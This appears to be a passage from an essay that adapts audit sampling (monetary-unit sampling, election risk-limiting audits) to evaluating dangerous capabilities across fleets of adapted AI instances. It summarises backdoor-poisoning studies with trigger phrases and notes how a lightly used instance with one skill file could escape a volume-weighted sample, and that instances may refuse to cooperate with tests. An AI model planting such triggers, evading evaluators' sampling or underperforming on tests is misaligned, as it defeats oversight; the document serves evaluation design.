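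The same reasoning applies to many errors at once. If the total overstatement is €50,000, the invoices that contain it must have a combined recorded value of at least €50,000, because no invoice can be overstated by more than its recorded value. In an account of €1,000,000, those invoices make up at least 5% of the euros, so 60 independent draws will miss all of them at most 4.6% of the time (0.95^60), however the overstatement is distributed. A miss is most likely when the invoices are entirely fictitious, such as fifty of €1,000 each, because they then make up exactly 5% of the euros. If the €50,000 were spread over 500 invoices of €1,000, each overstated by 10%, half the euros would be in misstated invoices and the sample would almost certainly include several.

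This argument works even if large invoices are no more error-prone than small ones, but it would fail without the ceiling. If an invoice recorded at €100 could be overstated by €50,000, that one item could make the account materially wrong, yet it would have only a 0.6% chance of selection.

The ceiling also limits how much an estimate from a single draw can vary. Taints between 0 and 1 that average μ per euro have a variance of at most μ(1 − μ). In the three-invoice account μ is 0.1, so the standard deviation of an estimate from one draw cannot exceed √(0.1 × 0.9) × €10,000 = €3,000. The fictitious €1,000 invoice reaches that maximum, so the worst result in the table is also the worst possible for an account of this size with that much overstatement.

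Sampling invoices with equal chances makes much poorer use of the fact that an invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded value. Suppose the €1,000,000 account has 2,000 invoices, the largest recorded at €20,000, and the auditor checks 60 chosen with equal chances. If all 60 are sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the invoices, or 100, contain errors. The simplest limit on the total overstatement assumes that each of those 100 is overstated by €20,000, which gives €2,000,000, twice the value of the account. The auditor could lower this limit by adding up the 100 largest invoices instead, or by dividing the account into groups of similar value and sampling each separately. A clean sample of 60 euros gives a limit of €50,000 without these extra steps.

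Errors that the auditor finds cause similar trouble. If 60 invoices selected with equal probability included one fictitious invoice of €20,000, the auditor would multiply it by 2,000 ÷ 60 and project an overstatement of about €667,000. Under MUS, each selected euro adds at most one interval, or €16,667, to the projection. The Stringer bound also relies on the ceiling, because its allowance for undetected errors assumes that no taint exceeds 1.

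### Election audits

Election auditors have made the role of the ceiling explicit. After a vote, officials can check the machine count by hand-counting some batches of ballots, such as those from one precinct. In *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) describe a design in which each batch's chance of selection is proportional to its error bound, the largest error it could contain. They note that financial auditors often do the same, using an account's recorded value as the bound.

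In an election, the relevant error is the amount by which the machines overstated the winner's margin. Suppose a batch has b ballots, and the machines gave w to the winner and r to the runner-up, for a reported margin of w − r. At worst, every ballot was really for the runner-up and the true margin is −b, so the error bound is b + w − r.

Two batches with the same number of ballots can have very different bounds. If a batch of 500 ballots reportedly went 450 to 50 for the winner, its bound is 500 + 400 = 900 votes. If the winner reportedly lost another batch of 500 by 450 to 50, its bound is only 500 − 400 = 100, because the machines cannot have added much to the winner's margin there. The design gives the first batch nine times the second's chance of being selected. This difference reflects only how much error each batch could hold, not how likely the machines were to miscount it.

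The resulting guarantee has the same form as the auditor's. In a two-candidate contest with 100,000 ballots and a reported margin of 10,000 votes, adding up b + w − r over all batches gives a total error bound of 110,000. If the reported winner did not win, the overstatements must total at least 10,000, so the batches that contain them must account for at least 1/11 of the total bound. With 32 independent draws, the audit would select at least one of those batches at least 95% of the time.

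Weighting by the number of ballots gives a weaker result. Moving one vote from the runner-up to the winner changes the margin by two, so the margin error in a batch can be up to twice its number of ballots. An error of 10,000 could therefore fit into batches with only 5,000 ballots, or 5% of the total, and an auditor who knew only the batch sizes would need 59 draws for the same assurance. For this reason, *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (Dopp, 2009) criticises the number of votes cast as an inaccurate measure of the possible error.

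The audits that Hall and colleagues tested in three California counties in 2008 measured how strongly the sample supported the reported election outcome. If the support was too weak, auditors were to count more ballots, up to a full hand count. A single error does not by itself overturn a result, since machines and people sometimes read the same ballot differently.

Some election audits assume a lower ceiling. Hall and colleagues cite a New Jersey law that let auditors assume machines had miscounted no more than 20% of the votes in any district. With a lower ceiling, it takes errors in more districts to change the outcome, so a smaller sample seems sufficient. But if a district can contain a larger error, the risk of missing a wrong outcome is higher than stated. Dopp defends such assumptions by arguing that people would notice if nearly all of a candidate's votes disappeared from a precinct,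 but concludes that candidates must then be allowed to add suspicious-looking batches to the random sample.

A similar guarantee for AI instances would require a limit on how much dangerous capability a given volume of adaptation could add. If evaluators had to assume that limit, the guarantee would be only as reliable as that assumption.

### Where the method fails for money

An item's recorded value limits how much it can be overstated, but not how much it can be understated. Suppose an invoice for €10,000 was entered as €100. Entered correctly, it would have had a 60% chance of selection in the example account, but at €100 its chance is 0.6%. The more an item is understated, the less likely the auditor is to select it. The error here is 99 times the recorded value, so if the auditor did select the invoice, they would project an understatement of €1,650,000 from it alone, which is more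 than the value of the whole account.

How much this matters depends on the type of account. Most errors in receivables are overstatements, but *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports that overstatements and understatements are about equally common in inventory. Errors in accounts payable, the money a company owes its suppliers, tend to be understatements. GAO recommends classical variables sampling if auditors expect understatements larger than the recorded amounts.

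Auditors can often avoid the difficulty by sampling from a different list. To check whether a company has understated its debts at the end of December, an auditor can sample the payments it made in January and February. A January payment for goods received in December should appear among the December debts. In GAO's example, the auditor finds a $10,000 payment that the company wrongly left out of accounts payable. The size measure is now the $10,000 payment, and the company had recorded none of it as owed, so the taint is 100%. An omission cannot exceed the payment used to find it, so the ceiling holds again and MUS works as usual.

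An item recorded at zero has no chance of selection. This is harmless in a test for overstatement, except in the rare case where the correct value is negative. But a customer balance of zero may mean that the company forgot to record a €30,000 sale. The auditor also cannot select negative items, such as credits owed to customers who overpaid, because they make the running total fall and so do not correspond to any range of euros.

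Auditors usually test items with zero or negative values separately. Under the European Commission's rules for EU funds, the main audit population includes only items with positive values. Zero and negative items form a separate population, for which authorities calculate no error rate. Authorities can sample this population separately or cover it when they audit the accounts as a whole.

Lakis and Masiulevičius (2017), in *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method*, mention another proposal, which is to add a small constant to items recorded at zero. Those items can then be selected, but this does not restore the ceiling. If the auditor treated each zero item as €10, its chance of selection would be about 0.06%. An unrecorded amount of €300 in a selected item would then project to about €500,000, and the auditor could infer very little about how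 much was missing from a sample without any such item.

Some transactions are missing from the records, and no set of weights can select them. Lakis and Masiulevičius point out that auditors have no easy way to establish that a list is complete, so they ask management and look for totals that seem out of line with other information. Lakis and Masiulevičius consider MUS poorly suited to liabilities because a company that wants to look healthier has a motive to leave debts out.

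The best remedy is to sample from an independent list. To test whether a company has recorded all its sales, GAO suggests selecting shipments from the warehouse's shipping log and tracing each one to the sales records. An auditor who starts from the sales records instead can find sales that never happened, but not shipments that nobody billed. The log must be reasonably complete for this test to work.

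Auditors often cannot use monetary-unit sampling (MUS) on a shipping log because the log doesn't show what each shipment was worth. GAO suggests choosing shipments at random or at regular intervals instead. Because this is less efficient, it recommends a sample at least 25% larger than MUS would need. It describes the 25% as a rough estimate, since the auditor cannot calculate the correct sample size without the individual amounts.

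## What breaks because capability does not add up as money does?

An account's total misstatement stays the same however the company divides its sales into invoices. But moving the same memories among AI instances can create or remove abilities, so a fleet has no total capability for a sample to estimate. The audit upper limit doesn't carry over either, because there is no known limit on how much capability an instance can gain from a given volume of adaptation. Weighting by volume still makes sense for harms that grow with use, but it does little against a danger that one lightly used instance could pose by itself.

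### The split-and-merge test

Suppose an invoice recorded at €10,000 is overstated by €2,000. If the company replaces it with two €5,000 invoices, each overstated by €1,000, the total misstatement is still €2,000, and it stays the same if the company merges them again. Every euro also keeps the same chance of selection, so the company cannot affect the audit by writing larger or smaller invoices.

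Suppose an instance can break into a company's network only because it remembers both the network's layout and how to get past the company's login system. If the operator moves one of these memories to a second instance, neither instance can break in, although the fleet stores as much as before. Merging the two memories in one instance restores the ability.

Let g(M) be the gain in test score that an instance gets from memory M. Capability would add up as money does only if g(A and B together) = g(A) + g(B) for any two separate memories A and B. In the break-in example, both terms on the right are zero and the left side is positive. If A and B are two scripts that do the same job, the left side is smaller than the right, because the second script adds nothing.

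Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested something close to the split in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one of their 65 tasks, four agents choose among three evacuation sites. One agent knows that the water is just below the bridge to one of the sites, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge. Across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. With the facts divided among several agents, accuracy was between 8% and 22%, depending on the model, and discussion raised it to only 30.1% on average. The figures before discussion match a fleet more closely, since instances that serve different users normally don't talk to each other.

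These results show that dividing the facts can remove an ability, but they don't show how often this happens. For 57 of the tasks, the researchers kept only candidates that agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some.

*MemRL* (2026) merged a memory bank for operating-system tasks with one for database tasks. Without memory, the agent succeeded on 67.4% of the operating-system tasks and 86.0% of the database tasks. Each bank raised the score on its own tasks, to 78.8% and 96.0%, and with the merged bank the scores were 78.4% and 96.0%. The two gains therefore combined almost as two invoice errors would. But the two kinds of task have little in common, and the agent's retrieval filter kept irrelevant memories out of the prompt. The experiment also included no task that needed both banks.

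Other results are harder to predict. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents generally did better as their pool of memories from different fields grew, although a mismatched memory could mislead them. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), memories learned with one user moderately improved another user's agent, even though the users' tasks hardly overlapped. *GitOfThoughts* (2026) describes a planned direct comparison of merged and separate memories and predicts little or no difference in accuracy. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the effect of several stored skills can be predicted from the effects of each.

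An evaluator could still add up every instance's score, or estimate that sum from a weighted sample. But the sum could change whenever the operator moved memories between instances, even if the fleet had learned nothing new.

Auditors face a similar problem when they test a company's internal controls. If two controls prevent misstatements only in combination, the PCAOB tells auditors to treat them as a single procedure. An evaluator could treat memories that work together as one item, but would first have to find out which memories do.

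### No ceiling on what a small file can add

An overstated invoice's taint, which is the overstatement divided by the recorded amount, cannot exceed 1. The equivalent figure for an AI instance would be its gain in capability per token of adaptation, which has no known maximum.

Short files can have large effects. Li, Liu and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills (folders of instructions, scripts and reference material). Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and from zero to 81.5% on one task, detecting network intrusions. The median instruction file in public skill collections is about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages.

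Longer skill files did not help more. Compact skills added 19.0 percentage points and standard-length skills added 21.5, but exhaustive documentation added only 0.7. Tasks that came with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, while tasks with one gained 18.0, although the tasks that needed more skills may also have been harder.

The same amount of experience can also produce very different gains. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) gave models a memory they could edit while working through 100 puzzles, each of which required combining four numbers arithmetically to make 24. Early on, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a short program that tries every combination and saved it for later puzzles. Its success rate rose from 10% to 99%, and only about 9 points of that gain came from more detailed instructions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same kind of memory but kept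 doing the arithmetic by hand, and its success rate rose from 12% to 14%.

Gains also depend on the base model. *MemRL* took a memory bank that one model had built on the expert exam HLE and gave it to three others. The bank raised Qwen3-235B's score by 38.1 points and GPT-5.2's by 21.7. Much of this benefit probably came from remembered solutions to particular questions, since the paper explains the first model's gains that way. Even so, an operator that replaces its base model could change every instance's gain without changing any instance's volume.

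Without a ceiling, the audit upper limit has no basis. For a clean sample, the general form of this limit is:

Upper limit = k × (Poisson factor ÷ sample size) × total size

Here k is the largest error that one unit can contain, which is 1 for euros. The earlier fleet had 1,000 instances and 109 million tokens. If a file of 1,200 tokens can add 81.5 points to an instance's score, k is at least 0.068 points per token, and it could be higher, since a shorter file might add just as much. Even with k at 0.068, a clean sample of 60 would put the upper limit on the fleet's total gain at about 370,000 points (0.068 × 3.00 ÷ 60 × 109 million). That limit is uninformative, because 1,000 instances with scores out of 100 cannot have more than 100,000 points in total.

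*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* explains that auditors can extend the multinomial bound to cover understatements, which have no natural ceiling, only if they know how large an understatement can be. An evaluator would need a comparable maximum for capability.

Capability can also fall, which raises a separate problem with totals. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks in *SkillsBench*, and three of the agents did 8 to 12 points worse when they wrote their own skills before starting than when they had none. In an account, an overstatement of €500 and an understatement of €500 cancel out, but one instance's loss of 20 points on a hacking test does not make an instance that gained 20 points any less dangerous. According to *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, HighBond's audit software enters projected understatements as 0.00 so that they do not reduce the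 upper limit. An evaluator should likewise count losses of capability as zero, so that they do not offset gains in other instances.

### One instance above the threshold

An account's total does not depend on how the error is distributed among invoices, but how an ability is distributed among instances matters a great deal if it becomes dangerous only above a certain level. Suppose that level is 60 points on a hacking test, and there are two fleets of 100 instances. In the first, every instance scores 30. In the second, 98 instances score 29 and two score 79. Both fleets average 30, but only the second has instances above 60.

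Auditors count transactions to estimate how often staff skip a required approval, and GAO has them compare the number of missing approvals with a tolerable rate. If that rate is 5%, a sample of 45 transactions with no missing approvals gives 90% confidence that the true rate is no higher (0.95^45 ≈ 0.10). Allowing for one missing approval raises the sample to 78. An evaluator could likewise count the AI instances that exceed a capability threshold, without adding up their scores.

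Counting exceedances still assumes that some rate of them is tolerable. A tolerable rate of 5% would allow 50,000 exceedances in a fleet of a million instances. If even one instance that could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack is too many, the evaluator has to show that there are none, and no small sample can do that. If the fleet contained only one such instance and all instances were equally likely to be selected, the evaluator would have to test 95% of the fleet to have a 95% chance of including it.

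Weighting by volume improves the odds of selecting a dangerous instance only if that instance is heavily used. In the fleet with 109 million tokens, 60 selections give a sampling interval of about 1.8 million tokens. An instance with a million tokens would have a 55% chance of selection, and one with 10,000 tokens would have a 0.6% chance. Selecting instances with equal probability would give each a 6% chance.

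The PCAOB requires auditors to examine individually any item that could reach the tolerable misstatement by itself. Only the large items in an account qualify. This rule doesn't help with a fleet where one dangerous instance is too many and the amount an instance has adapted doesn't limit how capable it can be, because every instance qualifies and the evaluator would have to test them all.

One exceedance can also lead to others, whereas an overstatement in one invoice does not spread to the rest of the account. Stored skills are ordinary files that work with different models, so a user can copy a dangerous one from instance to instance.

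Despite this objection, sampling can find a widespread problem, although a clean sample cannot rule out an isolated one. If 5% of a fleet could break into computer networks, a random sample of 60 would probably reveal it, and the operator would urgently need to know.

### A barely used instance with one decisive file

An instance that has adapted little but has one decisive skill or document is like an understated invoice, whose chance of selection is too small for the error it contains. Suppose a user gives a new instance a single 1,200-token file that takes it above the threshold. With a sampling interval of 1.8 million tokens, the instance has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being selected.

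In monetary-unit sampling, overstating an invoice makes it more likely to be selected. But adding a decisive file to an AI instance barely changes that instance's chance of selection, and a user who knew how the evaluator sampled could keep the chance low by adding the file to a new instance.

Adaptation volume can also keep growing after the ability has stopped improving. Once GPT-4o had saved its program, it could learn little more about the game from the remaining puzzles, but each one would have added to its volume. An evaluator who weighted by volume would have become more and more likely to select it for no good reason.

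Volume may still be a useful guide on average. In experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, agents with longer memories exposed passwords more often. But the ceiling on overstatements applies to every invoice, while this tendency holds only on average, so it does not reduce the risk from an exception.

### Training examples do not add up either

The same problem arises within a single instance when adaptation changes its weights. Two studies of harmful training data suggest that the amount each example contributes to the result is not fixed, so an evaluator may not be able to treat the harmful fraction of the data as a taint. However, both studies measured unwanted behaviour rather than skill.

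In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents to the training text, meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack's success depended on the number of harmful documents and very little on their share of the data. With 250 documents, it worked at every model size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

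Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers used examples meant to make a model comply with dangerous requests when the prompt contained a particular phrase. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

An evaluator who used the harmful share as the taint would therefore have recorded almost zero for models that reliably misbehaved when they saw the phrase. The effect was not proportional to the number of harmful documents either, since 100 documents did not work. If fine-tuned instances behaved the same way, dividing 250 harmful documents among three of them would give each about 83, which might affect none of the three.

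Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours, and more complex ones may need more data. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect in some cases, so the rest of the data sometimes matters.

Clean data can make harmful data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 970 examples. When all the examples were harmful, 6.7% of the model's answers to test questions were misaligned, meaning hostile to human interests or otherwise harmful in intent, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% were harmful and the rest were clean examples of similar tasks, 15.7% of answers were misaligned. These test questions came with the same instruction as the harmful examples. With an ordinary instruction, the rate hardly changed.

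A small image classifier showed a larger effect. After training that included 500 mislabelled digits, it misread 9.8% of the test digits that carried a certain mark. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled examples of the same digits raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 correctly labelled examples of other digits lowered it to 6.2%. The researchers suggest that similar, correctly labelled examples provide a contrast that helps the model learn when the unwanted behaviour applies.

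Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models and data they constructed for the purpose, so the effect may be rare in ordinary use. They also cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened the harmful effect or made no difference. But they conclude that a reviewer cannot always tell whether some training data is harmless without looking at the rest. An auditor checking for overstatements doesn't have this problem, because the other items in an account don't change whether an invoice is false.

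### Use, scores and exposure as substitutes for capability

Defenders of volume weighting can reply that harm may grow with use even if capability does not. An instance that writes a million pieces of code has more opportunities to introduce a security flaw than one that writes ten. Unlike capability, harmful outputs also add up. If the operator splits an instance's traffic between two identical copies, the expected number of harmful outputs stays the same, and that number can never exceed the total number of outputs.

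Suppose one instance answers a million requests and 0.1% of its answers are harmful, while another answers 1,000 requests and half are harmful. The first produces 1,000 harmful answers and the second 500, so an evaluator who wants to estimate the total is right to give more weight to the first.

This reply works for frequent, limited harms, but not when a single successful use could be disastrous, such as helping someone carry out an attack. The reply also supports weighting by current or expected use, which can differ greatly from adaptation volume. For example, an instance with years of stored conversations may now have no users.

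Another reply is that test scores have a maximum, which seems to restore the ceiling. If the base model scores 20 out of 100, no instance can gain more than 80 points. Li, Liu and colleagues report a similar measure called normalised gain, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement:

Normalised gain = (score with skills − score without) ÷ (1 − score without)

If scores run from 0 to 1, the error in an instance's score cannot exceed 1, however much the instance has adapted. Election auditors set the chance of selection in proportion to the largest possible error. Under that rule, every instance should have an equal chance, so the maximum score is an argument against weighting selection by how much each instance has adapted.

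An evaluator could instead treat normalised gain as the taint, count losses as zero, and weight each instance by volume. The audit formula would then work, and if 60 selected instances showed no gain, it would give an upper limit of 5% of the maximum for the volume-weighted average gain. But an average of 5% could mean that every instance has improved slightly, or that instances with 5% of the volume have reached the top score and the rest have not changed.

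The ceiling is also a limit of the test rather than of the ability. Two instances may both get full marks for finding known security flaws even if one is much better at finding new ones. The scores would not show the difference, and the upper limit would not cover it.

Finally, an operator can set its tolerance in units of exposure, for example by requiring that instances above the threshold account for no more than 5% of the fleet's adaptation volume. Unlike capability, this volume-weighted share adds up across the fleet as it stands, and it cannot exceed 100%. Similarly, the PCAOB lets auditors judge a control by both how often staff failed to apply it and the monetary amount of the transactions affected.

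The operator may not have a good reason to accept that tolerance. In the fleet with 109 million tokens, 5% is 5.45 million tokens, which would allow five heavily used instances above the threshold or 545 lightly used ones, more than half the fleet. These two cases may be about equally bad if the concern is insecure code and token volume is a fair guide to how much code each instance writes. But if the concern is that any one of the instances could help with a serious attack, the second case is far worse, and the operator should set its tolerance as a number of instances.

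## What can a volume-weighted sample of AI instances still show?

A volume-weighted sample can put an upper bound on the share of a fleet's adaptation that lies in instances above the capability threshold. If an evaluator makes 60 draws and finds no instance above the threshold, that bound is about 5%. The same sample gives much less information about how many instances are above the threshold, and almost none about whether a particular lightly used instance is.

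### Three targets

An evaluator might want to know any of three things about a fleet. Let N be the number of instances, Vᵢ the adaptation volume of instance i, and cᵢ its score on a capability test. Let Yᵢ be 1 if that score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

The instance share is the fraction of instances above the threshold, each counted once:

Instance share = Σ Yᵢ ÷ N

The volume-weighted share is the fraction of the fleet's adaptation volume that lies in those instances:

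Volume-weighted share = Σ VᵢYᵢ ÷ Σ Vᵢ

The highest capability is the best score of any instance in the fleet:

Highest capability = max(c₁, c₂, …, c_N)

An operator can use the instance share to work out how many instances it would have to fix. The volume-weighted share is more useful if harm grows with volume, and the highest capability matters most if a single instance could cause a disaster.

The two shares can differ widely. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes a hypothetical account with five items totaling $2,000, in which one item, recorded at $100, is wholly false. It makes up 20% of the items but only 5% of the dollars.

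Every day, the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates what fraction of views went to posts that broke a given policy (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). This is a volume-weighted share, calculated with the formula above but with a post's views in place of Vᵢ. A count of bad posts would not reflect what users experienced, because one post may receive many views and another none.

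The following fleet shows how the targets differ. A unit of volume could be a conversation or a thousand tokens.

| Group | Instances | Units each | Total units | Share of instances | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 50% |
| Medium | 900 | 1,000 | 900,000 | 8.2% | 45% |
| Light | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 90.9% | 5% |
| Fleet | 11,000 | | 2,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

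If all the heavy instances and no others exceed the threshold, the instance share is 0.9% and the volume-weighted share is 50%. If all the light instances and no others exceed it, the shares are 90.9% and 5%.

### Why the audit arithmetic works for volume

Volume can be meaningfully totaled across instances, although capability cannot. An instance's contribution to the volume-weighted share, VᵢYᵢ, is its whole volume if it exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise. A high-volume instance and a low-volume one that both exceed the threshold together contribute 10,010 units. No instance can contribute more than its own volume, so the upper limit that auditors rely on also applies here.

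In audit terms, every taint is either 0 or 1, so the evaluator is estimating an ordinary proportion, the fraction of volume units that belong to exceeding instances. This calculation is simpler than the auditor's because the exact binomial limit applies directly and the evaluator doesn't need the Stringer bound.

The total describes the fleet only on the day of the test, because moving or merging memories can change which instances exceed the threshold.

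### A clean sample of sixty

Suppose the evaluator makes 60 independent draws from the 2,000,000 units and tests the instance to which each unit belongs. On average, 30 draws fall on heavy instances, 27 on medium ones and 3 on light ones. Some instances will be drawn more than once, so the evaluator will test about 56 different instances and count each result once per draw.

None of the 60 sampled instances exceeds the threshold. If instances above the threshold held a fraction q of the volume, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^60, which falls to 5% when q is 4.87%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that such instances hold no more than 4.87% of the volume, or about 97,400 units.

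Nine heavy instances and a few smaller ones would hold that much volume, and so would 9,740 light instances, which are 89% of the fleet. The sample therefore rules out the possibility that exceeding the threshold is common among heavy and medium instances, but nearly every light instance could still be above it.

Looking at each group separately helps a little. Dobi and colleagues reuse one daily sample to estimate prevalence by country, by part of the site or by the age of the content. An evaluator could likewise divide the 60 results by group. Thirty clean heavy draws give a 95% limit of 9.5% of the heavy instances, and 27 clean medium draws give 10.5% of the medium ones. Three clean light draws give a limit of 63% of the light instances, or about 6,300, still more than half the fleet. About one sample in 22 (0.95^60) includes no light instances and so gives no information about them.

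Now suppose the evaluator gives every instance an equal chance of selection, and again makes 60 draws and finds no exceedance. The arithmetic is the same, but the limit now applies to instances, so no more than 4.87% of them, or 535, exceed the threshold. In the worst case, these are all 100 heavy instances and 435 medium ones, which together hold 72% of the volume. On average, only about one draw in 110 falls on a heavy instance, so 58% of such samples would include none.

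| | 60 volume-weighted draws | 60 equal-chance draws |
|---|---|---|
| 95% limit on volume-weighted share, if clean | 4.9% | 72% |
| 95% limit on instance share, if clean | 89% | 4.9% |
| Chance of drawing one particular heavy instance | 26% | 0.5% |
| Chance of drawing one particular medium instance | 3% | 0.5% |
| Chance of drawing one particular light instance | 0.03% | 0.5% |

Each design gives a tight limit on one share and a loose limit on the other. The evaluator has to decide which share matters before drawing the sample.

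All these limits assume that the test recognises every exceedance. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for what happens when labels are imperfect:

Measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Here r is the fraction of true cases that the labeller detects, and f is the fraction of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose a capability test never gives a false alarm (f = 0) but detects only half of the instances that have the ability (r = 0.5), perhaps because the others refuse to cooperate. The 4.9% limit then applies to half the true share, so the limit on the true share is 9.7%.

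### The most capable instance

The best score in a sample is a lower limit on the highest capability in the fleet. If one tested instance scores 75, the fleet's maximum is at least 75. This conclusion requires no probability theory. The sample gives no upper limit on the maximum unless the evaluator knows more about the untested instances.

The last three rows of the table show why. Suppose exactly one instance in the fleet exceeds the threshold. Sixty volume-weighted draws have a 26% chance of selecting it if it is heavy (1 − 0.995^60), but only a 0.03% chance if it is light. For a 95% chance, the evaluator would need about 600 draws for a heavy instance and about 599,000 for a light one. Since the fleet has only 11,000 instances, testing them all would take far less work.

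The evaluator can still make a weaker claim about the highest-scoring instances. If the best of the 60 scores is 48, then with 95% confidence, instances that would score above 48 hold no more than 4.9% of the volume. Otherwise, the sample must have missed a set of top-scoring instances that together hold more than 4.9% of the volume, which happens less than 5% of the time. This works even if the evaluator didn't choose a threshold in advance, but it doesn't limit how far above 48 those instances might score.

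### Recovering the number of instances

To estimate the instance share from a volume-weighted sample, the evaluator would have to correct the plain proportion of exceedances, which estimates the volume-weighted share. Penn State describes the same bias in a survey of job openings, where the sample average overstates the number of openings per firm if larger firms are more likely to be selected.

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator removes the bias. An instance's chance of selection on one draw is Vᵢ ÷ 2,000,000, so for 60 draws:

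Estimated number of exceedances = (1/60) × Σ Yᵢ × 2,000,000 ÷ Vᵢ, summed over the draws

Each heavy exceedance in the sample adds 3.3 instances to the estimate, each medium one adds 33, and each light one adds 3,333. With these weights, the average sample of 30 heavy, 27 medium and 3 light draws represents 100 + 900 + 10,000 = 11,000 instances, the size of the fleet. If a sample contains three light instances, all above the threshold, and no other exceedances, the plain proportion is 3 in 60, or 5%, but the reweighted estimate is 10,000 instances.

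The estimate is right on average but varies widely from sample to sample. Suppose 5% of each group exceeds the threshold, which makes 5 heavy, 45 medium and 500 light instances, or 550 in total. In about 86% of samples, the 60 draws include none of those 500 light instances, and the estimate averages only about 50. In the other 14%, the draws include at least one, and the estimate is 3,333 or more. Hardly any sample gives an estimate near 550.

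The standard deviation of the estimate is about 1,290 instances. If every instance had an equal chance of selection, it would be about 310, which is much lower but still large relative to the true value of 550.

An exceedance counts as one instance whatever its volume, which is a problem because dividing 1 by the chance of selection gives 200 for a heavy instance and 200,000 for a light one.

Dobi and colleagues monitor this problem with a figure called the effective sample size, which is roughly how many equally weighted observations would be as informative as the weighted sample. If aᵢ is the weight of each observation, it is:

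Effective sample size = (Σ aᵢ)² ÷ Σ aᵢ²

For the average sample from this fleet, with weights of 3.3, 33 and 3,333, the effective sample size is 3.6. This means the 60 draws can estimate how many instances have a given property only about as precisely as fewer than four draws made with equal probability.

When a few observations have large weights, mistakes in them also have a large effect on the estimate. One false alarm from a light instance would add 3,333 exceedances. Dobi and colleagues therefore check whether a few heavily weighted positives dominate an estimate. When an alert fires, Pinterest labels the same posts again and sends the most influential ones to human experts before it accepts the change as real. An evaluator should retest any light instance that exceeds the threshold before reporting a count.

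None of this affects the volume-weighted share. Its 95% limit from 60 draws is 4.9% with no exceedances, 7.7% with one and 10.1% with two, whether the instances are heavy or light.

### Random samples of live traffic

An evaluator may weight by volume without intending to. One who picks messages at random from live traffic, as Williams and colleagues did, and then tests the instances that handled them is using probability-proportional-to-size (PPS) sampling, with message count as the size measure.

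OpenAI's published usage statistics are also based on messages. OpenAI says its first release of these data used 100,000 consumer messages a month. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers the period to September 2026, still uses a sample of messages. The share of messages about writing, for example, therefore reflects heavy users more than light ones and is not the share of people who use ChatGPT for writing.

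Sampling by conversation instead of by message also changes how likely each instance is to be selected. When conversations are drawn at random, an instance's chance of selection is proportional to its number of conversations, regardless of their length. If one instance has had a single conversation of 200 messages and another has had 20 conversations of ten messages each, a random message is equally likely to come from either, but a random conversation is 20 times as likely to come from the second.

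Researchers who want to describe both conversations and users can draw two samples. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) drew about 1,000 conversations from each day between April and September 2024. They separately drew about 250 users for each number of active days, from one up to 50 or more, and collected everything those users had written to the chatbot. Most users were active on only a few days, so an equal-chance sample of users would have contained few heavy users. More active users wrote more complex messages and brought more complex and professional tasks, so a sample of conversations would poorly represent the typical user.

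Traffic sampling is further limited as a way of selecting instances because it weights them by current use instead of adaptation volume. An instance with no messages in September therefore cannot be selected in a September sample.

The operator may also leave some traffic out. OpenAI's usage statistics exclude deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and users who do not let the company train on their messages. That is reasonable for measuring usage, but someone who had built a dangerous instance might well delete the conversations or get banned. If an evaluator sampled with the same exclusions, the upper limit would not cover those instances.

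Conversations that reach a reviewer because someone complained are worse still, because their chances of selection are unknown. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrate the problem using AI conversations in which users had rated every response. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then calculated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. The error persisted as the sample grew, and the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. They could have corrected the average by weighting if they had known each response's chance of selection. An evaluator who samples live traffic should therefore record each selected instance's message count so that the results can be corrected later.

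### Users, messages and the messages of flagged users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how much the unit of counting can change a result. The company estimated in October 2025 that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users active in a given week (about one in 1,400) but in 0.01% of messages (one in 10,000). These figures concern users' distress rather than an AI system's capabilities, but the same arithmetic applies to capability tests.

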